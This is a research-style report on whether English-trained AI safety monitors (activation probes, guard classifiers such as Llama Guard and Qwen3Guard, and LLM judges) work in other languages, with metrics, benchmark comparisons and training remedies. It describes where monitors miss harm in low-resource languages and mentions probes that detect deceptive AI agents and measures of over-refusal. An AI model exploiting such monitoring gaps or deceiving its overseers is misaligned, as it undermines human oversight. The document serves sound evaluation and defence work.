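# Do AI behaviour auditors trained on English work in other languages?

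## The three kinds of auditor and what it means for one to transfer

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text in answer to a request. The companies that build these models, and the outside bodies that test them, need to know how often the answers are harmful, deceptive or needlessly unhelpful. There are usually too many answers for people to read, so other software does most of the checking. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test in twelve South Asian languages, involved some 60,000 replies. An auditor is a tool that automatically labels or scores a model's behaviour, and the model being inspected is the audited model. Developers use three main kinds of auditor. A probe is a small classifier that works on the numbers inside the audited model as it processes text. A safety classifier, or guard model, is a separate model trained to label text safe or unsafe. An LLM judge is a general-purpose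 language model that grades another model's reply using written instructions called a rubric.

An auditor trained on English transfers if it still works when the conversation is in another language, such as Swahili or Telugu. Researchers have done most of their safety work in English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024. English-only papers outnumbered all the others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024, and Chinese, the second most studied language, received about a tenth as much attention as English. Of the English-only papers, 50.6% never name the language they study. The review covers all kinds of safety research and gives no separate count for auditors, but when papers don't name the language, it is hard to tell which languages a tool has been checked in.

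### From text to verdict

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each of its layers it represents every token as a long list of numbers, the token's activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind gets from these numbers to a verdict. The team collects example texts with a label on each, attack or harmless, runs them through the model and saves the activations from one middle layer. It then fits a list of weights, w. For a new text of n tokens with activations x₁ to xₙ, the simplest probe computes

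score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

and flags the text if the score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, exceeds a threshold. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, use a plainer recipe still. They subtract the average activation of harmless prompts from the average activation of harmful ones, scale the difference to length one, and score each new prompt by how far its activation lies along that direction.

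A probe can depend on English through its labelled examples. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) fitted their probe on English activations alone and then used it to score nine other languages. The threshold can also depend on English. Kramár and colleagues choose theirs to minimise a weighted average of error rates on a validation set, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives, which are harmless texts worded to resemble harmful ones. These weights express a policy that can apply in any language, but the threshold depends on the probe's scores, which may shift when the language changes. The probe also depends on the audited model's own activations. If that model had little training in Amharic, its activations on Amharic text may be poor inputs for even a good probe.

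A safety classifier takes text as input, not activations. Given a request, with or without the reply, it outputs a label or a probability of harm. It learns to do this from labelled examples. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are of this kind. The language of the training examples matters here too, as does the list of harms the labellers used. Someone again has to choose a cut-off. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), on safeguards for Anthropic's Claude models, sets it at the point where each system refuses 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. That rate applies to the collection's mixture of languages, and the rate in any one language could be much higher or lower.

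An LLM judge needs no training for the task, and its verdict depends heavily on a prompt. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) reproduces a prompt that gives the judge the name of a safety standard, its definition, a general principle and detailed rules, followed by the user's request and the model's reply. The judge must answer with the single word "safe" or "unsafe". For a longer conversation, the judge runs once per turn, and the whole conversation counts as unsafe if any turn does. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of 33 papers, calls this design direct scoring and distinguishes it from designs in which the judge writes its reasoning first.

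English usually enters a judge through the rubric. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) keeps the instructions in English and the text under judgement in the target language, so that a badly translated prompt cannot affect the result. *Beyond Binary Labels* instead matches the template to the language of the sample, English or Chinese. English instructions apply English definitions of harm to every language, while translated ones may no longer define quite the same thing. If a judge gives only a one-word verdict and is too lenient in Thai, there is no score threshold to lower, so its user has to rewrite the prompt or change the judge.

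People trust an auditor because someone has compared its labels with human ones, and that comparison is also made in a particular language. For *IndicSafe*, bilingual reviewers checked a 5% sample of the judge's verdicts across all twelve languages. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared two guard models with human labels on replies in Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, but the annotators read GPT-5's Korean translations. A mistranslated Swahili reply would count against a guard model even if its label fitted the original.

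### The model's failure and the auditor's failure

If a user asks in Swahili for help with a violent crime and the audited model gives it, the model has failed. If the auditor then labels the reply safe, the auditor has failed too. Neither failure implies the other. For example, a model could refuse every harmful request in a language for which no working auditor exists.

Much of the research on multilingual safety evaluates only the model. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) organises 50 studies under four themes: methods for making models safe, risks, benchmarks, and the transfer of safety training between languages. Several of the methods are multilingual guard models, but none of the themes is the accuracy of the grading tools. The familiar finding that models refuse fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages is also about the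 model. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) adds that multilingual benchmarks establish that such failures exist but often do little to explain them.

However, every such finding depends on labels, which often come from an auditor. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared two judges from different model families. Their measurements of over-refusal, where a model turns down harmless requests, were very close, but their verdicts on harmful compliance varied substantially. Auditors can also disagree more in some languages than in others. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and Llama Guard 3 agreed on 90% to 97% of replies in English, Chinese, Italian and Thai, but on an average of 71.67% across Swahili, Bengali, Nepali, Korean, Hungarian and Afrikaans. If each reply has one correct label, one of the two was wrong on each of the remaining 28%, so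 their average error rate in those six languages was at least 14%. It could be higher, because both could also be wrong on replies where they agreed.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) separates the two failures most clearly. It describes a joint exercise in which government AI safety institutes tested two models in ten languages and had both people and an LLM judge label the replies. The human labels measure the models' behaviour, and by those labels an average of 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The judge's labels differed from the human ones by more than 5% in six of the ten languages, which shows the judge's error, or at least its disagreement with a small pool of annotators. The largest gaps were in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%), so the judge disagreed with the annotators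 even in a language with abundant training text, such as Japanese.

### Judging a request and judging a reply

An auditor may label what the user asked or what the model answered, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. The evidence on probes is mostly about requests. Kramár and colleagues study only input monitoring and leave probes on model outputs to future work. Aziz and colleagues score the final token of the prompt, as do Balani and Panda, who state that their probe captures what the model has computed about the input before it writes anything. A probe of this design could flag every harmful request in Telugu without showing whether the model complied.

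The prompts in a multilingual test are also often fairly short, on-topic translations of an English benchmark, while replies are the model's own prose in a language it may write badly. Vij and colleagues found more invented content and gibberish in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. Testing on prompts could not have exposed their judge's most common error in several languages, including English, which was to accept a reply that opened with a warning and then supplied the harmful content.

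Some probes do work on replies. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) averages activations over only the assistant's response to detect deception. GPT-4o labelled the responses as honest or deceptive, so one kind of auditor, a judge, set the standard for another, a probe. Any weakness of the judge in a given language would therefore affect the probe's score.

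### The measures

For an auditor that detects harmful replies, *recall* is the share of harmful replies that it flags, and the *false-negative rate* is the share it misses, so the two add up to 100%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless replies that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged replies that are harmful. *F1* combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

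All of these change with the threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful reply scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1.0 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is what guessing would give. An auditor with a high AUROC can still detect poorly at the threshold used in practice. *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of deception by AI agents, reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that looks for falsification. With a threshold that allows false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe catches 56.8% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% it catches 18.9%.

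Precision also depends on how common harmful replies are. Given 10,000 replies of which 100 are harmful, an auditor with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate flags 90 harmful replies and 198 harmless ones, so its precision is 31%. If 1,000 of the replies are harmful, it flags 900 harmful replies and 180 harmless ones, and its precision is 83%. Models that comply with harmful requests more often in low-resource languages produce more harmful replies there, so precision and F1 can look better in those languages even though the auditor has not improved.

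The share of cases on which two raters agree is misleading for a related reason. If 95 of 100 replies are safe, a judge that always answers "safe" agrees with a perfect human annotator on 95 of them but detects none of the five unsafe ones. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is how often the raters would agree by luck, given how often each uses each label. The always-safe judge has a kappa of 0 because its observed agreement and chance agreement are both 95%.

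Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, give a real case from veterinary medicine. Two examiners looked at the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide whether each dog was fit to breed. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%. But one examiner passed 58 dogs and the other 53, so they would have agreed on 86% by chance alone, and kappa was 0.18. Only one of their agreements was on a dog that failed. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the data so that passes and fails were about equally common, with the same 53 agreements, kappa rose to 0.77. Fleiss' kappa, which handles more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also correct for chance. *Measuring agreement among several raters* notes that the paradox affects all kappa-like measures, so a kappa from a language with few harmful replies is hard to compare with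 one from a language with many.

### Three conditions for transfer

An auditor can fail in a new language in more than one way, as an invented example shows. The auditor in this example scores each reply and flags any that scores above 5, a threshold that works perfectly in English.

| Language | Harmful replies score | Harmless replies score | AUROC | Recall with a flag above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
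| English | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.0 | 100% |
| Second language | 3, 4, 5, 6 | −1, 0, 1, 2 | 1.0 | 25% |
| Third language | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.5 | 0% |

In the second language every harmful reply still scores above every harmless one, so separation is perfect. But all the scores are two or three points lower, and the auditor flags only the reply that scores 6. Calibration has failed, because the English threshold no longer gives the English error rates. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 restores full recall with no false alarms, and finding that value takes only a few labelled examples in the second language.

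Moving the threshold doesn't help in the third language. Harmful and harmless replies have the same scores, so any threshold flags equal shares of both. A threshold of 2.5, for example, flags three out of four of each. The auditor needs different training data or a different underlying model. An audit that reports only recall at the English threshold would show a bad result in both the second and third languages, without showing that the second is easy to fix. An audit that reports only AUROC would miss the second language's problem. Published work on real probes has found both problems. Aziz and colleagues report shifted scores in low-resource languages, and Balani and Panda report a loss of separation in such languages when the harmless prompts are hard negatives.

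Both diagnoses depend on a third condition, that "harmful" means the same thing in each language. Annotators follow a labelling convention, which is a stated or unstated rule for what counts as harmful, as a refusal or as an invalid reply. Yong and colleagues mention that "banana" is used in South-East Asia as an insult for people of Asian descent who are seen as having adopted Western values. An annotator there may label a sentence harmful that an annotator elsewhere would consider harmless. Measured recall then falls even though no score has changed, so a change in labels can be mistaken for a change in scores.

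An auditor transfers if its scores still separate the cases, its threshold still gives the same error rates, and the labels used to score it still mean the same thing. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the other two.

### Resource tiers and mixed text

Papers on this subject usually sort languages into high-, mid- and low-resource tiers by how much text or data exists for training, but they draw the lines in different places. Aziz and colleagues class a language as high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, medium if it makes up 0.1% to 1%, and low if it makes up less. Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020), in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, defined six classes, from 0 for languages with almost no data to 5 for those with the most, by counting Wikipedia pages and the labelled datasets in two catalogues.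 *No Language Left Behind* (2022), Meta's project for machine translation between 200 languages, counts a language as low-resource if it has fewer than a million translated sentence pairs.

| Language | Aziz and colleagues (web text) | Joshi and colleagues (datasets and Wikipedia) | *No Language Left Behind* (translations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | low | class 2 | high |
| Amharic | low | class 2 | low |
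| Hebrew | medium | class 3 | high |
| Korean | medium | class 4 | high |

Sources disagree about which languages are low-resource. Balani and Panda place Swahili in their low tier, citing the training data of the *No Language Left Behind* model, but that project's own list classes Swahili as high-resource. *Who Bridges Safety?* counts Korean and Hungarian among its lower-resource languages, while Joshi and colleagues put both one class below the top. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), an analysis of 150 papers, found little consensus on the term. Some definitions were based on data, others on the number of speakers or experts, on money and politics, or on a community's say in what gets built. A result for "low-resource languages" is therefore safest to read as a result for the particular languages tested.

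Tiers also classify one language at a time, but many texts mix languages. Code-switching, or code-mixing, means alternating between languages within a conversation or a single sentence, and it is ordinary speech for many bilingual people. Script can vary too. Arabic speakers often write online in Arabizi, which is Arabic spelled with Latin letters. Models also mix languages. Vij and colleagues saw mixed-language replies in every language they tested except English and French. One reply to a prompt written entirely in Telugu switched between Telugu and English. An auditor of replies may therefore have to handle mixed text even when every user writes in one language.

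## Safety classifiers on text in other languages

Safety classifiers are the easiest auditors to compare across languages because several of the best-known ones are free to download, so a researcher can run them all on one translated test set. Many published comparisons use the same set, PolyGuardPrompts, and the way it was built limits what their scores can show.

### The test set behind most comparisons

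*PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) started from WildGuardMix, an English collection of single exchanges between a user and a chatbot, some real and some machine-written. GPT-4o translated the 1,725 exchanges in the test portion into 16 other languages, drafting each translation, criticising it and then revising it. The result is about 29,000 exchanges in English, Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Swedish and Thai. Kumar and colleagues copied three labels from each English original to its translations: whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal.

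People checked only a sample of 50 items in each of the 16 languages, split evenly between the test set and a training set, and between requests and replies. The sample therefore included only about a dozen test replies per language. Three bilingual crowd workers judged each item, and each worker judged ten. They gave the translations an average of 81 points out of 100. They also labelled both the English text and its translation as harmful or safe. The majority labels for the two versions nearly always matched (Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.94, with a low of 0.76 in Japanese), although the same workers judged both versions and may have tried to be consistent.

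They agreed much less with one another, with alpha between 0.33 and 0.48 in every language, including the original English. If people disagree this much about what is harmful, a classifier is unlikely to match every label, and a difference of one or two points between classifiers means very little.

### Scores on replies

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2025) compares the team's own classifier, Qwen3Guard, with seven others on the replies in PolyGuardPrompts. The table gives F1 scores for harmful replies, from 0 to 100. Qwen3Guard can also label a reply "controversial", which counts as unsafe here.

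| Classifier | Languages of its safety training | English | Spanish | Russian | Japanese | Arabic | Eight others (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | English | 74.5 | 71.7 | 71.5 | 68.0 | 44.4 | 58.8 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | English | 76.9 | 72.0 | 70.8 | 65.7 | 63.6 | 69.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | several | 69.7 | 67.2 | 69.2 | 65.8 | 62.6 | 65.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | several | 66.4 | 55.3 | 55.5 | 49.6 | 46.8 | 52.2 |
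| PolyGuard-Qwen | 17 | 77.7 | 71.8 | 70.4 | 72.6 | 77.2 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | English, Chinese and at least 15 others | 79.3 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 76.5 | 78.6 | 77.5 |

The performance of classifiers trained on English drops more in some languages than in others. WildGuard drops 3 points in Spanish and 30 in Arabic. Llama Guard 4 drops at least 10 points in every non-English language the Qwen Team lists, and 20 in Arabic, while the older and smaller Llama Guard 3 drops only 7 in Arabic. Evidently, neither stated multilingual support nor a larger model guarantees a small drop.

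WildGuard and Nemotron were both trained to classify safety using only English examples, yet Nemotron scores 19 points higher in Arabic. The general language models they were built on may be part of the reason. *MrGuard* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2025) lists Mistral-7B as the base of WildGuard and Llama 3.1 8B as the base of Nemotron, and a base model that had learned more Arabic would give the classifier more knowledge of the language to draw on. The two classifiers were also trained on different examples, so this comparison can't show whether the base models contribute to the gap.

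PolyGuard-Qwen, which Kumar and colleagues trained on all 17 languages, does no better than WildGuard in Spanish and slightly worse in Russian. Its advantage is in languages like Arabic, where WildGuard fails. Only Qwen3Guard scores nearly the same in every language in the table.

### Scores on requests

A classifier's F1 can fall further on requests than on replies when the text is not in English. The Qwen Team also ran the classifiers on WildGuardMix's test exchanges in English and in its own Chinese translation. Nemotron's F1 fell from 77.5 in English to 69.4 in Chinese on replies, and from 81.6 to 60.7 on requests, more than twice as far.

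Averages over nine languages show the same weakness. In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) report that Nemotron scored 68.5 on the replies in PolyGuardPrompts and 57.6 on the requests. On a second test set, which this NVIDIA team built, it scored 79.0 on replies and 63.9 on requests. Llama Guard 3 scored lower on replies (60.5) than on requests (71.8) on that second set. A classifier's score on requests can therefore underestimate or overestimate its score on replies.

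### Missed harm and false alarms

F1 alone does not show which kind of mistake a classifier makes, because low precision and low recall pull it down alike. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 replies are harmful:

| Invented classifier | Harmful replies flagged (of 100) | Harmless replies flagged (of 900) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29 | 1 | 97% | 29% | 44.6 |
| B | 90 | 214 | 30% | 90% | 44.6 |

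Almost everything Classifier A flags is harmful, but it misses 71 harmful replies. Classifier B misses only 10 but raises 214 false alarms. A needs a lower threshold and B a higher one, yet they have the same F1, which is close to WildGuard's 44.4 on Arabic replies. The Qwen Team doesn't report precision or recall by language, so either pattern of errors could explain its Arabic figure.

Other tests do show under-flagging. Kumar and colleagues ran classifiers on collections that contain only toxic or unsafe text, so the share a classifier flags is its recall. Llama Guard 3 flagged 40% of an English collection, 11.5% of a set of Thai tweets and 9.6% of a Ukrainian collection. DuoGuard, a small multilingual classifier, flagged 93.7% of the English texts and 0.7% of the Ukrainian ones. Differences in content between the collections are unlikely to explain all of DuoGuard's fall from 94% to under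 1%.

Different classifiers can also make opposite errors in the same language. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested safety classifiers on requests in ten African languages. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful requests, while the others tended to flag harmless ones.

A classifier can learn to over-flag text in other languages if its developers translate only the harmful prompts in its training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI's report on its classifier for requests, describes an early version trained this way. Non-Latin script was a strong sign of harm in the training data, so the classifier learned to treat the script itself as evidence. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

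To fix this, the team included both harmful and harmless prompts in every language in the training data. For each narrow type of harm, a language model wrote a harmful English prompt and a harmless one on the same topic, with much of the same vocabulary. A request for help with arson, for example, might be paired with a prompt about how investigators analyse a fire. Other models then translated both prompts into 46 languages. The team also limited how many examples each language could contribute, which kept English at about 37% of the training data.

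Astroware reports the remaining errors by group of languages, for a small model (0.8 billion parameters) and a larger one (4 billion):

| Group | False positives, small | False negatives, small | False positives, larger | False negatives, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
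| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

The Indic and Southeast Asian groups may each contain only one language, Hindi and Thai respectively. Astroware's overall false-positive rates of 23.9% and 19.2% match the group averages if each group is weighted by its number of languages in PolyGuardPrompts: ten European, three East Asian, and one each for English, Arabic, Hindi and Thai. *HaloGuard 1.0* presents these figures as a separate evaluation and treats it as reassuring that the small model's F1 is 86.1 both here and on PolyGuardPrompts, but the two may be the same test.

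The false-alarm rate no longer varies consistently with script. The small model flags harmless prompts in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic about as often as harmless English ones, and those in Indic and Southeast Asian languages about three times as often. Astroware compares these rates with 4.3%, its English rate on other, apparently easier test sets, which makes every group look worse. The small model's F1 for the Indic group is 66.2, only about six points better than flagging every prompt. If about 43% of the test prompts are harmful, as the published rates imply, a classifier that did that would score 60.

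Astroware attributes the higher false-alarm rates in Indic and Southeast Asian languages to these groups having the smallest shares of harmful examples in training, but its own breakdown contradicts this. Harmful prompts made up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, but only 25.4% of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data, where false alarms are far rarer. Poor translations or a weaker base model could also be responsible, but the published figures don't show which.

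### Training on more languages

The most direct remedy is to translate the English training data. Kumar and colleagues translated WildGuardMix's training portion into 16 languages, producing 1.47 million examples, and added 430,000 real conversations from two public chat logs, labelled by GPT-4o. They fine-tuned two general models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on this data. The better one scored 87.1 on the requests in PolyGuardPrompts and 74.1 on the replies, compared with 68.0 and 65.7 for Llama Guard 3. When they removed translations that an automatic check rated poor, one model got worse on most test sets and the other improved.

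The NVIDIA team's experiment isolates the effect of the data better, because its new classifier and Nemotron V2 use the same base model and English source data. The team translated that data into eight languages, and the average F1 over eight sets of test scores rose from 64.2 to 81.7. Adapting the content to each culture before translation added another 1.1 points. For this step, one language model picked out examples tied to a particular culture and another rewrote them. In the Indian version, for example, a joke about Jews became a joke about Sardars. Synthetic jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, and stricter filtering added another 1.4 points, so plain translation accounts for most of the gain.

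The team filtered the data by translating each example back into English, running Nemotron V2 on it and discarding the example if the label had changed. This catches bad translations, but it also removes any example whose harm is lost in the translation back into English. An English-trained classifier would be most likely to miss that kind of harm.

A developer may not need every language in the training set. Joshi, Paul and colleagues tested a classifier on replies in 17 languages. It scored 80.4 when trained on two languages, 84.2 when trained on four, and only 84.7 when trained on twelve.

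In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) chose their training languages by clustering. They translated a set of jailbreak prompts into 100 languages and ran the translations through XLM-R, a multilingual model that turns text into lists of numbers. They averaged the lists for each language and used a standard algorithm to sort the 100 averages into eight clusters. They then took one or two well-resourced languages from each cluster, 13 in all, translated about 30,000 English safety examples into them and fine-tuned XLM-R on the result.

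Training on Hindi, for example, is expected to help with Marathi too, because XLM-R represents the two similarly. In a test of this, a model trained only on Hindi averaged 86.3 on Indic languages, and one trained only on Chinese averaged 82.7. On East and Southeast Asian languages, the Chinese-trained model led by less than a point, 85.8 to 85.1. Training on a language from the same cluster therefore helps, but a fair amount also transfers from outside the cluster. For Sindhi, training on Hindi matched training on Sindhi itself (86.1 against 85.6), and for Assamese it came close (83.9 against 84.7).

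On 11 low-resource languages absent from training, the larger CREST model's average F1 ranged from 82.6 (Icelandic) to 86.3 (Javanese), compared with 86.3 in English. But some of the six test sets in the average, such as StrongReject, contain only harmful requests, so false alarms can't lower the scores on them. In JailbreakBench, half the behaviours are harmless, and a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of 66.7. The model scored 78.1 there in English, 71.5 in Hausa and 68.6 in Thai.

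Yang and colleagues trained MrGuard, a classifier of requests, to explain its verdicts. They had GPT-4o-mini translate a small sample of English prompts into Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and Russian, then relabel each translation. They discarded any example whose new label differed from the English one. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a justification for each remaining label, and the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the justifications and labels together.

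A second stage used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for each correct verdict. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the prompts with slang, local places and food. The team translated the rewrites back into English and rated them as harder the more they differed from the original. They trained the model on easy prompts in the first round and harder ones in the next two.

On MultiJail, a set of translated jailbreak prompts, MrGuard scored 97.4 in languages it had trained on and 96.2 in others. WildGuard scored 74.8 and 50.8 on the same two groups of languages. GuardReasoner, which gives reasons as MrGuard does but trained only on English, scored 91.9 and 78.3. Reasoning may therefore help even without multilingual data, although GuardReasoner also trained on more English examples than WildGuard. On another multilingual set, XSafety, MrGuard's F1 fell from 93.5 to 88.8 without the reinforcement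 learning stage.

Yang and colleagues also measured how often MrGuard gives the same verdict on a prompt in English and in another language. It was more consistent than rival classifiers, especially on unsafe prompts, though they had not trained it directly for consistency. Consistency is a weak test by itself, since a classifier that flags everything is perfectly consistent. MultiJail and XSafety consist mainly of prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, so they have few harmless prompts that could reveal over-flagging.

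All these remedies depend on machine translation, which fails most often in the languages with the least data. Astroware found that one translation model produced repetitive loops in over 27% of its Yoruba output. Another refused a request in Swahili, and the refusal entered the training data under a harmless label because the filter searched for English words. A model used to check that translations kept their harmful intent rejected 29 of 30 Amharic translations that manual review found accurate. Astroware switched that check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

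Azime and colleagues used native speakers instead. Their dataset, AFRIGUARD, covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. The language model Grok 3 generated scenarios in English for the countries where people speak these languages, and wrote two safe and two unsafe requests for each. Three native speakers rated the scenarios for plausibility and cultural accuracy, and three labelled each request. Google's translation service then produced the African-language versions, which annotators reviewed and corrected.

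Nearly half the existing safety classifiers scored 53.1 or lower on these requests, measured by a weighted F1 that averages over the safe and unsafe classes. About half the requests are safe, so random guessing would score around 50. General-purpose models did better. The best open one, a 9-billion-parameter model adapted to African languages, reached 90.6 without any special safety training from the team. Ability in the language seems to have mattered more here than specialising in safety.

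The team also trained a classifier to detect refusals in model replies. Its F1 score was above 90, compared with below 70 for an existing multilingual detector that does not cover African languages. The refusals in the dataset are clear ones that Grok 3 was instructed to write. Azime and colleagues found that models often answer unsafe requests in these languages with broken or irrelevant text that neither refuses nor helps. A detector trained on clear refusals may handle such replies less well.

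### How far multilingual training has closed the gap

On PolyGuardPrompts, the gap in reply scores between English and Arabic is 30 points for WildGuard and less than one for Qwen3Guard-4B and PolyGuard-Qwen. The small gaps don't establish that multilingual training has solved the problem, because the training and test sets often have the same origin. PolyGuard's training data and PolyGuardPrompts are translations of two portions of one English collection. CREST was trained on translations of the English dataset Aegis 2.0, and one of its six tests is a translation of that dataset's test portion. The NVIDIA team's own test set comes from the same source and pipeline as its training set.

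Kumar and colleagues ran an experiment that shows how much this matters. They trained versions of PolyGuard on the translations alone, on the real conversations alone and on both. These are the results for the version based on Qwen2.5:

| Training data | PolyGuardPrompts (F1) | Four other test sets (F1) | Collections of unsafe text (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translations only | 85.0 | 74.6 | 79.8 |
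| Real conversations only | 64.7 | 74.6 | 82.3 |
| Both | 83.8 | 74.9 | 81.3 |

Training on translations raises scores by 20 points on PolyGuardPrompts but does not raise them on other benchmarks. The gain seems to come more from familiarity with WildGuardMix's style of request and its labels than from general skill in the 17 languages. The even scores across languages are still an achievement, since WildGuard, which was trained on the English version of the same data, sees its scores fall sharply in Arabic. They show that a classifier can recognise a familiar kind of harm after translation.

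Scores vary more between languages on text from other sources. PolyGuard flagged only 46.5% of the toxic Thai tweets, although Thai is one of its training languages, and 85.3% of an English toxic collection. An older English-trained classifier, Aegis-Defensive, flagged 67.3% of the same tweets, though it may also raise more false alarms. Some of the shortfall could come from differing definitions of harm, because an insulting tweet isn't necessarily a harmful request. Even Qwen3Guard-4B varies more on RTP-LX, a toxicity set that people translated and annotated, scoring 91.6 in English and an average of 79.8 across thirty of the other languages.

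CREST shows a similar drop. The larger model averaged about 86 on translated tests in English and several unseen languages, but scored 56.8 on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a naturally collected set whose labels reflect local norms. Bansal and Mishra cite this result as a sign of the limits of machine-translated data. The smaller CREST model scored 69.4 on the same set, so language coverage can't be the whole explanation. The larger model reached 81.8 on another naturally collected set, in Indic languages.

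Differences in labels make it risky to compare scores between papers. Kumar and colleagues, who had GPT-4o relabel the prompts because some were innocuous, report an F1 of about 26 for Llama Guard 3 on the non-English part of XSafety. Joshi, Paul and colleagues report 40.8 on a selection of languages that includes English, and Yang and colleagues report about 61. The classifier and the benchmark have the same names each time, but the labels or the mix of languages differ, so a reader could mistake the gap between 26 and 61 for the effect of a better training method.

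PolyGuardPrompts has no low-resource languages because Kumar and colleagues lacked models good enough to extend their method to them. AFRIGUARD allows a like-for-like comparison for such languages, since each request exists in both English and an African language. Azime and colleagues fine-tuned a small, 270-million-parameter classifier on an expanded version of this data, using both the English and African-language text. It was competitive with much larger safety classifiers but still scored higher on the English versions than on the African-language ones.

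## Language models as judges of replies in other languages

General-purpose models did better than specialised safety classifiers on Azime and colleagues' African-language requests, which makes them attractive as judges in languages that no classifier covers well. Whether their verdicts on replies can be trusted depends on how consistent and how accurate they are, and the two are easy to confuse. A judge is consistent if it gives the same verdict on the same reply in two languages, and accurate if its verdicts match those of competent human raters.

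Consistency is easier to measure than accuracy. A researcher can translate a set of replies, run the judge on every version and count how often the verdict changes, without finding anyone who reads the other languages. But consistency alone is little evidence of accuracy, since a classifier that flags every reply is perfectly consistent. Accuracy guarantees some consistency, but a judge that is right about 90% of replies in each of two languages may still give different verdicts on 20% of them, if its mistakes fall on different replies.

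### Verdicts on the same answer in many languages

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five judges on reading comprehension, school mathematics, translation, summaries and dialogue, across a total of 25 languages. None of the tasks concerns safety. Each dataset has the same items in several languages, and the judges graded the datasets' own reference answers, so the right verdict was always "correct". To measure how consistently a judge graded the same items from one language to another, Fu and Liu treated each language as a separate rater and calculated Fleiss' kappa. They report an average of roughly 0.3, but the 25 yes/no results they list average 0.24, and the 25 results for grades from 1 to 5 average 0.17.

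These kappas are harder to read than they look, because nearly all the correct verdicts carry the same label. The last column below shows how often verdicts in two languages matched, as implied by the other two columns:

| Judge and task | Reference answers accepted | Kappa across languages | Matching verdicts in two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, reading comprehension | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
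| Llama 3.3, reading comprehension | 79.0% | 0.07 | 69% |
| GPT-4o, reading comprehension | 92.0% | 0.37 | 91% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |

GPT-3.5 accepted almost every answer in every language. Its kappa was low because its few rejections fell on different answers in different languages. Llama 3.3 had a similar kappa but gave contradictory verdicts on about three answers in ten. GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study on summaries, where it rejected a third of the reference answers. Fu and Liu suspect that GPT-4o applies a stricter standard, and some of the reference summaries may also be poor. Either way, choosing a judge by kappa alone would be a mistake, because the rank correlation between accuracy and kappa on yes/no verdicts across the five judges ranged from −0.5 to 0.7 depending on the task.

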